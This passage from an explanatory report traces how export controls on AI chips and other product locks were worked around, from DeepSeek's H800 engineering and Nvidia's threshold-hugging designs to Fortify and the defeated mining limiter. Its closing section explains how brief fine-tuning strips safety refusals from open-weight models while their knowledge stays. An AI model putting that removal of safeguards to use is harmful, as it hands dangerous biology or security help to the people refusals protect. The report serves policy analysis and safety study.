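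V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. This design saves much calculation but requires a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for a token had to travel to its experts and back. DeepSeek estimated that this communication took about as long as the calculation, so the chips would have been idle about half the time if the two had not overlapped.

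DeepSeek's main remedy was a schedule it calls DualPipe. The company divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line. DualPipe feeds batches of examples into the line from both ends and pairs them so that the chips calculate for one batch while another's data are in transit. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, nearly all the communication took place while the chips were calculating. To do this, DeepSeek had to store two copies of the model's weights and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle traffic.

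DeepSeek also designed the model to suit the hardware. Inside a server, NVLink carried 200 GB/s in each direction, but between servers each chip had a network link of only 50 GB/s. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, its data would have needed eight transfers over the slower network. DeepSeek therefore put a group of 32 experts in each server and allowed a token to use experts in at most four servers. The network sent the token's data to each of those servers once, and NVLink passed it to the right chips inside. The drawback was that a token could miss a well-suited expert because it was in a fifth server.

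DeepSeek reduced the load on the links in two other ways. It sent data to the experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which halved the volume. It also saved enough memory elsewhere to train without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues say would have been inefficient with the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth.

Zhao and colleagues later measured the 2,048 chips running at about 44% of their rated 16-bit speed. Gaps in the assembly line took up about two seconds of each 20-second step. The 44% somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because V3 did most of its heavy calculation on 8-bit numbers, which the chip can in theory process twice as fast.

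Nvidia sold the H800 with the H100's computing power for AI work. A slow link between chips makes a cluster less efficient, but DeepSeek recovered much of that efficiency through software and model design, without altering the chips.

### How much the slow link still cost

DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a buyer of H800s could train a model close to the best of its time. It is much weaker evidence about how much the slower link hindered training, because nobody has published a matching run on H100s. Even a matching run could understate the effect, because DeepSeek had already designed V3 to avoid most of the waiting for data, and the model might gain little from being moved unchanged to H100s. A team that planned for H100s from the start could use tensor parallelism, or let tokens go to any server, and might do considerably better. Comparing V3 with that team's best model would measure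 the restriction's effect more fairly, but it would be much harder.

The low price of the run does not settle the question either. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. That saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design and would have been just as large on H100s.

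Not all of DeepSeek's engineering was a response to the export rule. The heaviest traffic ran between servers, over network links that Nvidia had not slowed, and an H100 cluster with the same network would have faced a similar bottleneck. NVLink's reduced speed more directly explains why DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism. Zhao and colleagues write that each server had eight fast network cards to compensate for the slower connections inside it.

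This still took considerable effort. DeepSeek built its own training framework and wrote its own communication routines, in places using low-level instructions for the chip. Few companies had engineers who could do this work in 2024. DeepSeek also experimented with a new number format that would have compressed the traffic further, but dropped it because converting the data could add 50% to 100% overhead to the exchange.

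Later buyers need less engineering work, because DeepSeek released its communication software for anyone to use. A company without such engineers could also have bought more chips. If communication takes as long as calculation and the two don't overlap, a 54-day run takes roughly 108 days, or needs roughly twice as many chips to finish on time. That is a large added expense, but a well-funded company or a government could afford it.

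The size of DeepSeek's cluster is another reason for caution. The network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over two thousand because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek expects the overlap to keep working in larger models as long as the ratio of calculation to communication stays the same, but a run on 2,048 chips cannot show whether that ratio would hold on tens of thousands.

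A limit on interconnect speed may also hamper fast answers more than it hampers training. A model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so overlapping the work of different users does not remove the communication delay from any one user's answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with links of 50 GB/s between chips, communication alone would hold V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. With 900 GB/s in each direction across 72 chips, as in a newer Nvidia system, the ceiling would be about 1,200. These figures are theoretical limits and do not compare the H800 with the H100.

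### Why the regulator dropped the criterion

In October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek published V3, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule were nearly as capable of training AI models as the chips the rule covered. It drew on press and other open reporting, public comments and intelligence. It published no measurements with this finding, so outsiders could not judge how close the chips were in capability. DeepSeek's results later suggested the same conclusion.

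The bureau then removed interconnect speed from the thresholds. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a measure against workarounds, and according to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the new rule would capture the A800 and H800. One commenter on the 2022 rule had asked the bureau to explain more clearly how to calculate interconnect speed. The bureau replied that it was retaining that parameter, but the revised thresholds in the same document do not include it.

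With the interconnect condition gone, computing power alone was enough to bring both chips under export controls. The A800 still had the A100's score of 4,992, and the H800 scored more than three times the threshold. Owners of chips already in China could keep using them.

The bureau kept the threshold on computing power and replaced the interconnect speed criterion with one for performance density. Lowering the interconnect limit, for example to 300 GB/s, would also have caught both chips, but Nvidia could have responded with a still slower link. DeepSeek later overlapped most of its traffic between servers with computation, using links of 50 GB/s in each direction, so a chip with a slower interconnect would probably still have been useful for training.

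## Chips built for the limits that followed, 2023 to 2026

After the bureau dropped interconnect speed as a criterion in October 2023, whether a data-centre chip needed a licence depended on its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Neither measures how fast a chip can read its own memory, which largely determines how fast it can generate text. Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, had little computing power but very fast memory.

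### Working out the two scores

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Manufacturers count that step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its highest score counts.

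Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic silicon with modern, non-planar transistors, so a maker cannot lower the figure by adding memory stacks or cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 74 MacTOPS, which gives it a TPP of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368/814, or about 2.9.

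For data-centre chips bound for China, the 2023 thresholds worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which had 25 days to object |
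| Anything lower | | Neither |

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 1.3% below 2,400. A chip in that range requires no notice if its performance density is under 3.2, as the H20's is, so Nvidia could sell it in China without seeking permission.

### Small chips, old chips and graphics cards

The density score is effective against small chips because dividing a powerful chip doesn't change its density. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres, giving a density of 7.5. A maker could divide it into three chips with a TPP of 2,000 each. All three would pass a limit of 4,800 on TPP alone, and a buyer could link them to regain the original computing power. But each has a third of the area as well as a third of the TPP, so its density is still 7.5 and it needs a licence.

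The maker could go further and cut the chip into four, each with a TPP of 1,500. These would pass at any density because the rule does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. The buyer would need more links between chips and would lose more time to communication, but the rule does not completely prevent this.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the bureau did not simply lower the TPP limit to 1,600 because that would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. Older chips do less work per square millimetre, so a density threshold lets many of them through.

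A maker can also lower the density by disabling part of a chip, because the disabled parts still count towards the area. Nvidia makes the H20 this way from the same piece of silicon as the H100, which has a density of about 19. An H20 buyer gets only 15% of the H100's computing power from the same amount of silicon, so the rule did put buyers at a disadvantage.

CSET explains that several chips on one circuit board count as a single product, so a maker cannot avoid the limits by mounting small chips side by side. Chips on separate boards are not counted together, and a buyer can still join boards into a server and servers into a cluster.

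Chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres are free of these controls below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density, and need only the notice above it. According to CSET, officials look at whether the designer included data-centre features, such as a socket for a fast connection, and at how the company advertises the chip. A card with a TPP of 4,700 and an area of 750 square millimetres, for example, has a density of 6.3. It would need a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, if it were sold for data centres, but neither a licence nor a notice if it were sold for workstations. Officials assess the use the maker intends, but a buyer may use the card differently.

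### Why the H20 generates text quickly

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. To generate one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it performs only about two operations with each weight. When the chip serves a single user, it spends nearly all its time reading weights.

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 GB. The H20 reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s), so it reads the weights once in 70/4,000 seconds, or 17.5 milliseconds. The H100 reads at 3.35 TB/s and takes about 21 milliseconds. The calculation needs 140 billion operations. Even the H20, at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, finishes them in about half a millisecond, and it can do most of them while it reads. A limit on computing power therefore hardly affects the total time.

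The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the H20 at 20% faster than the H100 for inference, which is almost exactly the ratio of their memory speeds. That figure describes inference at its most favourable to the H20. In practice, companies usually serve many users from one chip, which then reads each weight once for the whole group but calculates separately for each user. The chip also has to process each user's prompt before it can answer, and it can process all the prompt's tokens together, which again requires few reads and much calculation.

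| Task with the 70 GB model | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One token for one user | 17.5 ms | 21 ms |
| One token each for 100 users | 47 ms | 21 ms |
| Processing a prompt of 2,000 tokens | 0.95 s | 0.14 s |

These are ideal times at rated speeds. They leave out the stored text of each user's conversation, which the chip must also read for every token. Long conversations add a lot of this reading, which shifts the balance back towards the H20. The H20 is therefore better than the H100 for some kinds of inference and clearly worse for others. Its TPP is 15% of the H100's, and it processes prompts as slowly as that suggests. But it generates text much faster than its TPP suggests, even for 100 users at once, and it had that capability when it passed the check.

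### What it would take to train on H20s

Training depends more on calculation speed than on memory bandwidth, because each chip processes a large batch of tokens every time it reads the weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days. The H800 calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20, so if calculation were the only bottleneck, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish in the same time. The H20's faster interconnect would have reduced that number slightly. The 2023 rule no longer limited interconnect speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 GB/s as the H100.

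A separate rule made large clusters of H20s unlawful in China. It bars exporters from supplying even uncontrolled chips if they know the buyer will use them in a "supercomputer", which the regulations define by total computing power within a given space. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach that threshold. A training run like V3's would take more than nine months on that many chips.

It is doubtful that buyers respected the limit. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, according to IFP, when China already had about a million. To stay within the rule, the three companies would have had to spread the new chips over almost 500 sites. IFP thinks this very unlikely, since large data centres are more efficient. It also suspects that Tencent had already trained a large model on an unlawful cluster of H20s. The evidence for that is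 weaker, because Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, and a small lawful cluster could have done it in four months or more.

Training was also coming to rely more on inference. Developers increasingly improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts, or by training it on text that another model wrote. Both methods require a great deal of inference, so a chip that is good only at generating text can do a growing share of the work of building a better model. IFP argued that the controls dated from a time when this share was small, and proposed adding memory bandwidth, or how fast a chip reads its memory, to the criteria.

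### A limit on memory bandwidth

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a supercomputer.

The bureau did not publish a new rule. It can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, which is quick, but competitors cannot look up the limit and outsiders cannot check whether a product meets it. Nvidia's description includes only the H20's own bandwidth, 4.0 TB/s. Press reports put the limit much lower, at 1.4 TB/s.

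Nvidia evidently designed to the threshold again, this time using the lower figure. Its next product for China, the RTX 6000D, used ordinary graphics memory instead of the H20's stacked high-bandwidth memory, and had a reported bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, about 0.1% below the limit.

This time the limit reduced performance much more. At 1,398 GB/s, a card takes 50 milliseconds to read 70 GB, nearly three times as long as an H20. Designers have less room to work around a limit on a task's bottleneck than a limit on something else.

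Three months after imposing the requirement, the administration reversed its policy and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipping the H20 to China, Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### Three million workstation cards

In September 2026 Nvidia announced the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for professional workstations. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, reports that it has 84 GB of memory, a power rating of 600 watts and 21,760 processing cores, the same number as Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card. Its memory bandwidth is 1,398 GB/s, according to the Chinese news site 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026). That matches the reported figure for the RTX 6000D.

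In *Nvidia built a 600 W workstation monster with 84 GB of memory*, Udinmwen (2026) was puzzled that the card has 28 memory chips but a narrow 416-bit connection to them. If Nvidia wanted to keep bandwidth under 1.4 TB/s, that would explain the narrow connection, though it may have had other reasons.

The newest account of the card's export status, Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (20 October 2026), describes the card as "fully compliant" with US restrictions on AI chips for China. This is a journalist's description, not a ruling by the bureau. It could mean that the card needs no licence at all, or that the card's TPP is above 4,800 and Nvidia has to give notice. The number of cores isn't enough to tell which, because TPP also depends on their speed and how Nvidia has configured them for AI calculations.

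The card's status probably also depends on its being a workstation product. 中华网 reports that Nvidia promotes it for rack-mounted workstations. Its owner can also divide it into two isolated parts with 42 GB each. Racks and shared cards are both common in data centres, so the card is close to the 2023 rule's category of products "designed or marketed" for data centres.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million cards for over $35 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Reuters. Orders of that size make sense only for servers, since the companies have little use for three million workstations. Nvidia told them that it could not fill the orders in full because they far exceeded its planned production. It can supply only about 10% of the cards, or some 300,000.

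A server can make up for slow memory by using several cards. If four cards each hold a quarter of the 70 GB model, each reads only 17.5 GB per token, which takes 12.5 milliseconds. If exchanging results between the cards adds 3 milliseconds, the server produces a token in 15.5 milliseconds, slightly faster than one H20. At the prices implied by the orders, four cards cost about $47,000 and an H20 cost about $12,000, so the bandwidth limit roughly quadrupled the price of this task but did not prevent it.

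Three million cards would have a combined memory bandwidth of about 4.2 million TB/s, or four-fifths of what the 1.3 million H20s would have provided. With 300,000 cards, the share falls to 8%. In this case, Nvidia's production plans limit Chinese buyers far more than the export rule does.

Nvidia's workstation cards of this generation are less suited to large training runs because they have no NVLink and exchange data through the server's standard slots, at about 64 GB/s in each direction. In the earlier example of combining gradients, H100 modules took 39 milliseconds to send 17.5 GB each, and the workstation cards would take about 270. DeepSeek showed that a skilled team can hide much of such a delay, but it had faster links inside each server. No one has shown that a leading model can be trained on cards like these. Although DeepSeek is one of the teams best able to work around the bans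 on shipping advanced chips, its chief executive, whom IFP quotes, said that the company's problem had never been money but those bans.

### Renting chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company can also use better chips without importing them, by renting computing time in a foreign data centre and sending its data and programs over the internet. The chips need no redesign or modification and keep their full capability. The restriction fails because it applies to where the chips go and who owns them, and the company can use them remotely without owning them.

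The Bureau of Industry and Security partly anticipated this in 2023, when it began requiring licences to send controlled chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It also asked for comments on possible rules for companies that rent out computing power. CSET pointed out at the time that Chinese companies could still rent from providers based elsewhere, including American ones.

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

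The US government acted against the practice three years after the 2023 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply controlled chips to some data centres, wherever they are in the world. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

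The rule also requires a licence when a data centre that bought chips for other customers starts renting a significant volume to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face restrictions on future supplies. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt from this last requirement if the necessary reports are filed.

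"Significant" also has a numerical threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives as a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have had 2.7 times the threshold TPP.

The new threshold applies to a cluster rather than a single chip, which is much closer to the government's concern. It also counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unit. A customer can still do a lot just below the threshold. If they ran at the H800's speed, 759 rented H100s could complete a training run like V3's in about five months. A customer that rented slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres would also apparently stay outside the rule. This would not help much with training,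 where the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would work well for inference, where different users' requests can be processed separately.

Two exclusions further limit the licence requirement. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, because the bureau does not consider them a comparable threat. The same chips can train a language model, so the data centre has to find out what its customer is using them for. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers only chips that the export regulations already class as advanced. Chips built to stay below the 2023 thresholds are therefore exempt from the new rule too, and a data centre can rent out any number of them.

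It is uncertain how firmly the bureau will enforce all this. The bureau said in its own press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. TechSpot reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as proof that the Commerce Department, the bureau's parent agency, had resisted the rule to the end.

### China's limits on buying American chips

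Chinese policy, as well as the US rules, affected which chips reached China. The Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips and has restricted their purchases of foreign ones. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to within 0.1% of the US limit. Demand for the chip was already weak.

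The RTX Pro 5500 has had a better reception. In September 2026 China's industry ministry asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many they planned to buy. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Beijing may relax its import curbs. The orders reported in October depend on Beijing's permission as well as Nvidia's production, so they are weaker evidence of how many chips will arrive than their size suggests.

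An American licence does not guarantee delivery. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has been willing to consider licences for chips far stronger than the H20, such as Nvidia's H200. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records, released by a House of Representatives committee, of licences that the bureau approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Chinese import curbs may be one reason the records confirm no deliveries. If hundreds of thousands of H200s had been arriving, Chinese companies would have had much less reason to order workstation cards by the million.

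## Limits that users switched off after purchase

Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the export limit on interconnect speed, but many other products are sold with their full capability intact and a lock that blocks part of it. American companies put such locks on web browsers they sold abroad in the 1990s, and Nvidia put one on its gaming cards in 2021.

### Forty secret bits out of 128

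A browser protects a credit card number sent to a shop by encrypting it, or scrambling it with a secret key. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values. An eavesdropper can try every value in turn, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

In the early 1990s the US State Department let companies export mass-market software freely only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) found no analytical basis for that number and describes it as probably a political compromise. To check a product, the department sent the company a key and some test data. The company encrypted the data with the product, which passed if the result matched the known answer.

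In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tried about 830,000 keys per second. The table shows how long that computer would take to try every key of a given length. The last column lists public searches from 1997, taken from *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997).

| Secret key | Possible keys | Time at 830,000 keys per second | Public search in 1997 |
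|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 3.5 hours on about 250 computers |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 11 years | 13 days on about 5,000 computers |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | About four months on tens of thousands of computers |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | None |

A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key.

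### A free program that restored the other 88 bits

The export version of Netscape's browser contained the same ciphers (encryption methods) as the American version. It could run a cipher with a 128-bit key, but kept only 40 of those bits secret and sent the other 88 unencrypted.

Farrell McKay wrote Fortify, a free program that made the browser keep all 128 bits secret. It changed the browser in a few places and added no new cipher. The browser's encryption was then as strong as the American version's, and users could reverse the change at any time. McKay announced a later version from Sydney in 1998.

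Netscape's next browser, Communicator 4, had a more elaborate restriction. US rules allowed strong encryption for banking, so the export version included full-strength ciphers but enabled them only for approved servers. Outside the United States, only certified banks could get approval. But the check for approval ran on the user's own computer, where Fortify could alter it. The altered browser used strong encryption with any server that supported it.

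The State Department had tried to rule out this kind of change. Its conditions for 40-bit software required that neither the user nor any other program be able to alter the encryption or its key length. Netscape's browser had no setting for changing either, but another program could rewrite the browser's file on the user's disk. Almost any program can be altered this way, so hardly any software could meet the condition if it was read literally.

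The department also treated finished programs more leniently than source code, the form in which programmers write them, because finished programs are harder to modify. In practice, Fortify removed most of that difficulty, because only McKay had to know how to modify the browser and everyone else could just run Fortify.

Foreign users could also get the American version by lying. Netscape offered it for download to people who said they lived in the United States or Canada, and a manager conceded to Computerworld New Zealand that the company could not stop others from claiming the same. After the US government relaxed its rules in January 2000, Netscape offered 128-bit browsers worldwide, as InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reported, so foreign users no longer needed Fortify to get strong encryption.

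### Products with a slot for encryption

US officials also controlled some products that contained no encryption. If a program had a "socket" into which customers could insert their own encryption, the State Department and the National Security Agency treated the program as an encryption product. The National Research Council describes this capability as "latent rather than manifest". In the notation used earlier, officials assessed C_b(x) for a small budget b instead of c(x). Companies generally accepted the practice but disliked following a rule that the regulations did not state.

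The US Commerce Department, which had since taken over regulation of most encryption exports, defined such products in *Encryption Policy* (2000). A product has an open cryptographic interface, or is "crypto-with-a-hole", if customers can insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. In a product with a closed interface, a digital signature or similar mechanism restricts access to the encryption. The department also defined "dormant cryptography" as built-in encryption that stays inactive until the manufacturer enables it, and controlled it as if it were active. The department was relaxing its rules by then, and companies could export products with open interfaces to the European Union and eight other countries under a licence exception.

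If the rules count dormant encryption as active, a maker gains nothing by locking it and has to remove it instead. Removing it can take away something lawful users need. Kerberos, a program that verifies users' identities, could also encrypt their messages. To avoid breaking the export rules, most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code and every call to it. This also removed the code that verified identities, although the rules exempted products that did only that.

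### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by having computers repeat a calculation as fast as possible. For graphics cards, this speed, called the hash rate, is usually given in millions of attempts per second (MH/s). In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying graphics cards in bulk, and gamers found them sold out. No law restricted mining on these cards, but Nvidia decided to limit it.

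In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia would limit Ethereum mining on its RTX 3060 card, which went on sale a week later. The card's driver, the software that controls it, would recognise Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Ethereum mining is easy to recognise because it consists almost entirely of reading memory at random locations. In *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, Smith (2021) reported not having seen the limiter slow the RTX 3060 in any other use.

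An Nvidia representative, quoted in *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. Smith and Cutress (2021) were sceptical in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, pointing out that miners needed to hack only one driver, which would then work on every RTX 3060.

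In March 2021 Nvidia released a driver that lifted the RTX 3060's cryptomining limit. Notebookcheck reported that the card's mining rate rose from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50. Nvidia told TechRadar, in *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The driver passed the handshake because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies remained available and did not expire, as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The driver did not unlock every card, because it ran only on Windows, while most large miners used Linux, and some checks on how the card was connected still worked.

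In May, Nvidia began making RTX 3060 cards with new firmware that did not work with older drivers, and added the limiter to new cards of three faster models. Cards of those three models that people had already bought kept their full rate, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

In August 2021, less than three months after the new version's release, an update to the mining program NBMiner restored up to 70% of the full mining rate. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* (2021) reported that an RTX 3060 Ti went from 30 to 40.5 MH/s. Another program used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time.

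On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that completely removed the limit on most of the cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that an RTX 3080 Ti's mining rate rose from 77 MH/s to about 109 MH/s. The software did not unlock two models with a newer limiter, but NiceHash soon restored 90% of their rate.

Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without the crypto-mining limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

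### What decides whether a lock lasts

A restriction lasts longest when the product physically lacks the capability. Along with the limiter, Nvidia announced mining cards without display outputs, so that miners could not later sell them to gamers as ordinary graphics cards. A software update cannot add the missing outputs. A maker can also leave a part in place but disable it in hardware, for example by permanently cutting a connection on the chip. Restoring the part would then mean repairing each chip individually, if repair is possible at all. A software lock is the weakest of these restrictions because the product keeps the working capability, as does an open-weight model trained to refuse harmful requests. Nvidia's limiter used the chip and firmware to protect the driver, but the card could still mine at full speed whenever its software allowed it.

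The cost of copying an unlock matters as much as the difficulty of finding one. Let F be the one-time cost of finding it, v the cost of applying it to each unit, g the owner's gain per unit and n the number of units. The work pays for itself overall if

n × (g − v) > F

Suppose it costs $1 million to find a way round a mining limiter, and each unlocked card earns an extra $2 a day for a year, or $730. If the unlock is a free download, about 1,400 cards cover the cost. If a technician has to spend $700 on each card, it takes more than 33,000 cards. If unlocking costs more than $730 per card, it loses money however many cards there are.

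A published unlock also changes the restoration gap. Before Fortify, a foreign user needed a skilled programmer to get 128-bit encryption out of an export browser. Afterwards, a download was enough, so the gap at a near-zero budget rose from zero to the full difference between the export and domestic versions. A test result for a locked product can therefore become outdated even if the product hasn't changed.

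The more people gain from an unlock, the more likely it is that one of them can find it. NiceHash said it had unlocked computing power for "millions of people worldwide" (The Cryptonomist, 2022), and a company with that many potential users can pay for months of work. But a large market isn't necessary. McKay gave Fortify away and worked with few resources, partly out of a belief that privacy is a right.

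Makers can fix the next version of a product much more easily than units they have already sold. Nvidia could put stricter firmware in new cards, but owners of older ones could keep a driver that worked. NiceHash did not reveal how its unlock worked. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggested that this was presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. Even if Nvidia had found a fix, miners would have had no reason to install it. A maker can force a fix on users only if the product depends on something the maker still controls, such as a server the product must contact.

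### When a delay is enough

A defender of locks can reply that they don't have to be permanent to be useful. The US government never expected export controls to stop strong encryption for good, and one of their two main purposes was to delay its spread. In 1996, before Fortify, the National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. American products dominated the market, and few foreign companies sold software with encryption built in. The council also noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, so lack of interest may partly explain the low use abroad.

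Many people never change the software they are given, so making strong encryption inconvenient helps an eavesdropping agency. It helps less against the people the agency most wants to overhear, because they have the strongest reason to look for something like Fortify. The council noted that major powers already used their own practically unbreakable encryption.

Nvidia's limiter did reduce miners' earnings. A miner who bought one of the newly limited cards at the end of May 2021 could have run it at half speed for 11 weeks, 70% for the next 38 and full speed for the last 19 before Ethereum mining ended. Over that time, the card would have done about 75% of the work of an unlimited one. Most of the loss came before May 2022. The full unlock that month was worth little because an RTX 3080 Ti by then earned only about $3.50 a day and would have taken nearly a year to pay for itself.

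It is less clear that gamers got more cards. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* reports that over 80% of the cards of that generation shipped that quarter had the limiter. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took this as a sign that most had gone to gamers, but the figure doesn't show who bought the cards. Fewer miners than Nvidia expected switched to its dedicated mining cards, which brought in $266 million that quarter against a forecast of $400 million.

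Delaying an unlock is most useful when the restricted capability will soon lose its value, as Ethereum mining did, or when the harm depends on how many people have the capability. If one user could cause the harm alone, the limit may stop protecting people after the first successful unlock.

Limits can also do harm long after they stop being useful. In 2015, researchers showed that some software still accepted another kind of weakened key from the export era, and that an attacker who could intercept a connection might exploit this. By then, breaking such a key cost as little as $100 in rented computing.

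## How fine-tuning undoes safety training

An open-weight model's refusals, like a graphics card's mining limiter, block a capability that the product still has. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that a little more fine-tuning removes most of the refusals and leaves the model's answers to biology or computer security questions about as accurate as before.

### Why the knowledge stays

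In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Some of that text covers chemistry, microbiology and programming, and the weights store much of that knowledge because it helps with prediction. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, many of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. It adjusts the weights to make refusal of such requests likely. It doesn't reward the model for losing its knowledge of chemistry, which it still needs to answer harmless questions.

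The usual training formula helps explain why a few examples can reverse safety training. For each example, training reduces the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives the example's answer. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model can only refuse or comply, and that safety training has brought it to 98% refusal. The push on the model's choice is then proportional to 1 − p. For another refusal example this is 0.02, so training on it changes almost nothing. For an example of compliance it is 0.98, which is 49 times as large.

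Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only hides it. They used small models and artificial tasks so that they could trace what happened inside the network. After one model had learned mainly to count the letter a in a string, they fine-tuned it to count b. In some versions of the experiment, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

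The fine-tuned model largely learned to compute g(f(x)), where f is the original ability and g is a small addition that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. When they deleted 5 to 15 of the network's processing units, the model could count occurrences of a again. They could also read this count from the model's middle layers, although its final answer no longer gave it. Retraining the model to count a took at most about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had started out counting b.

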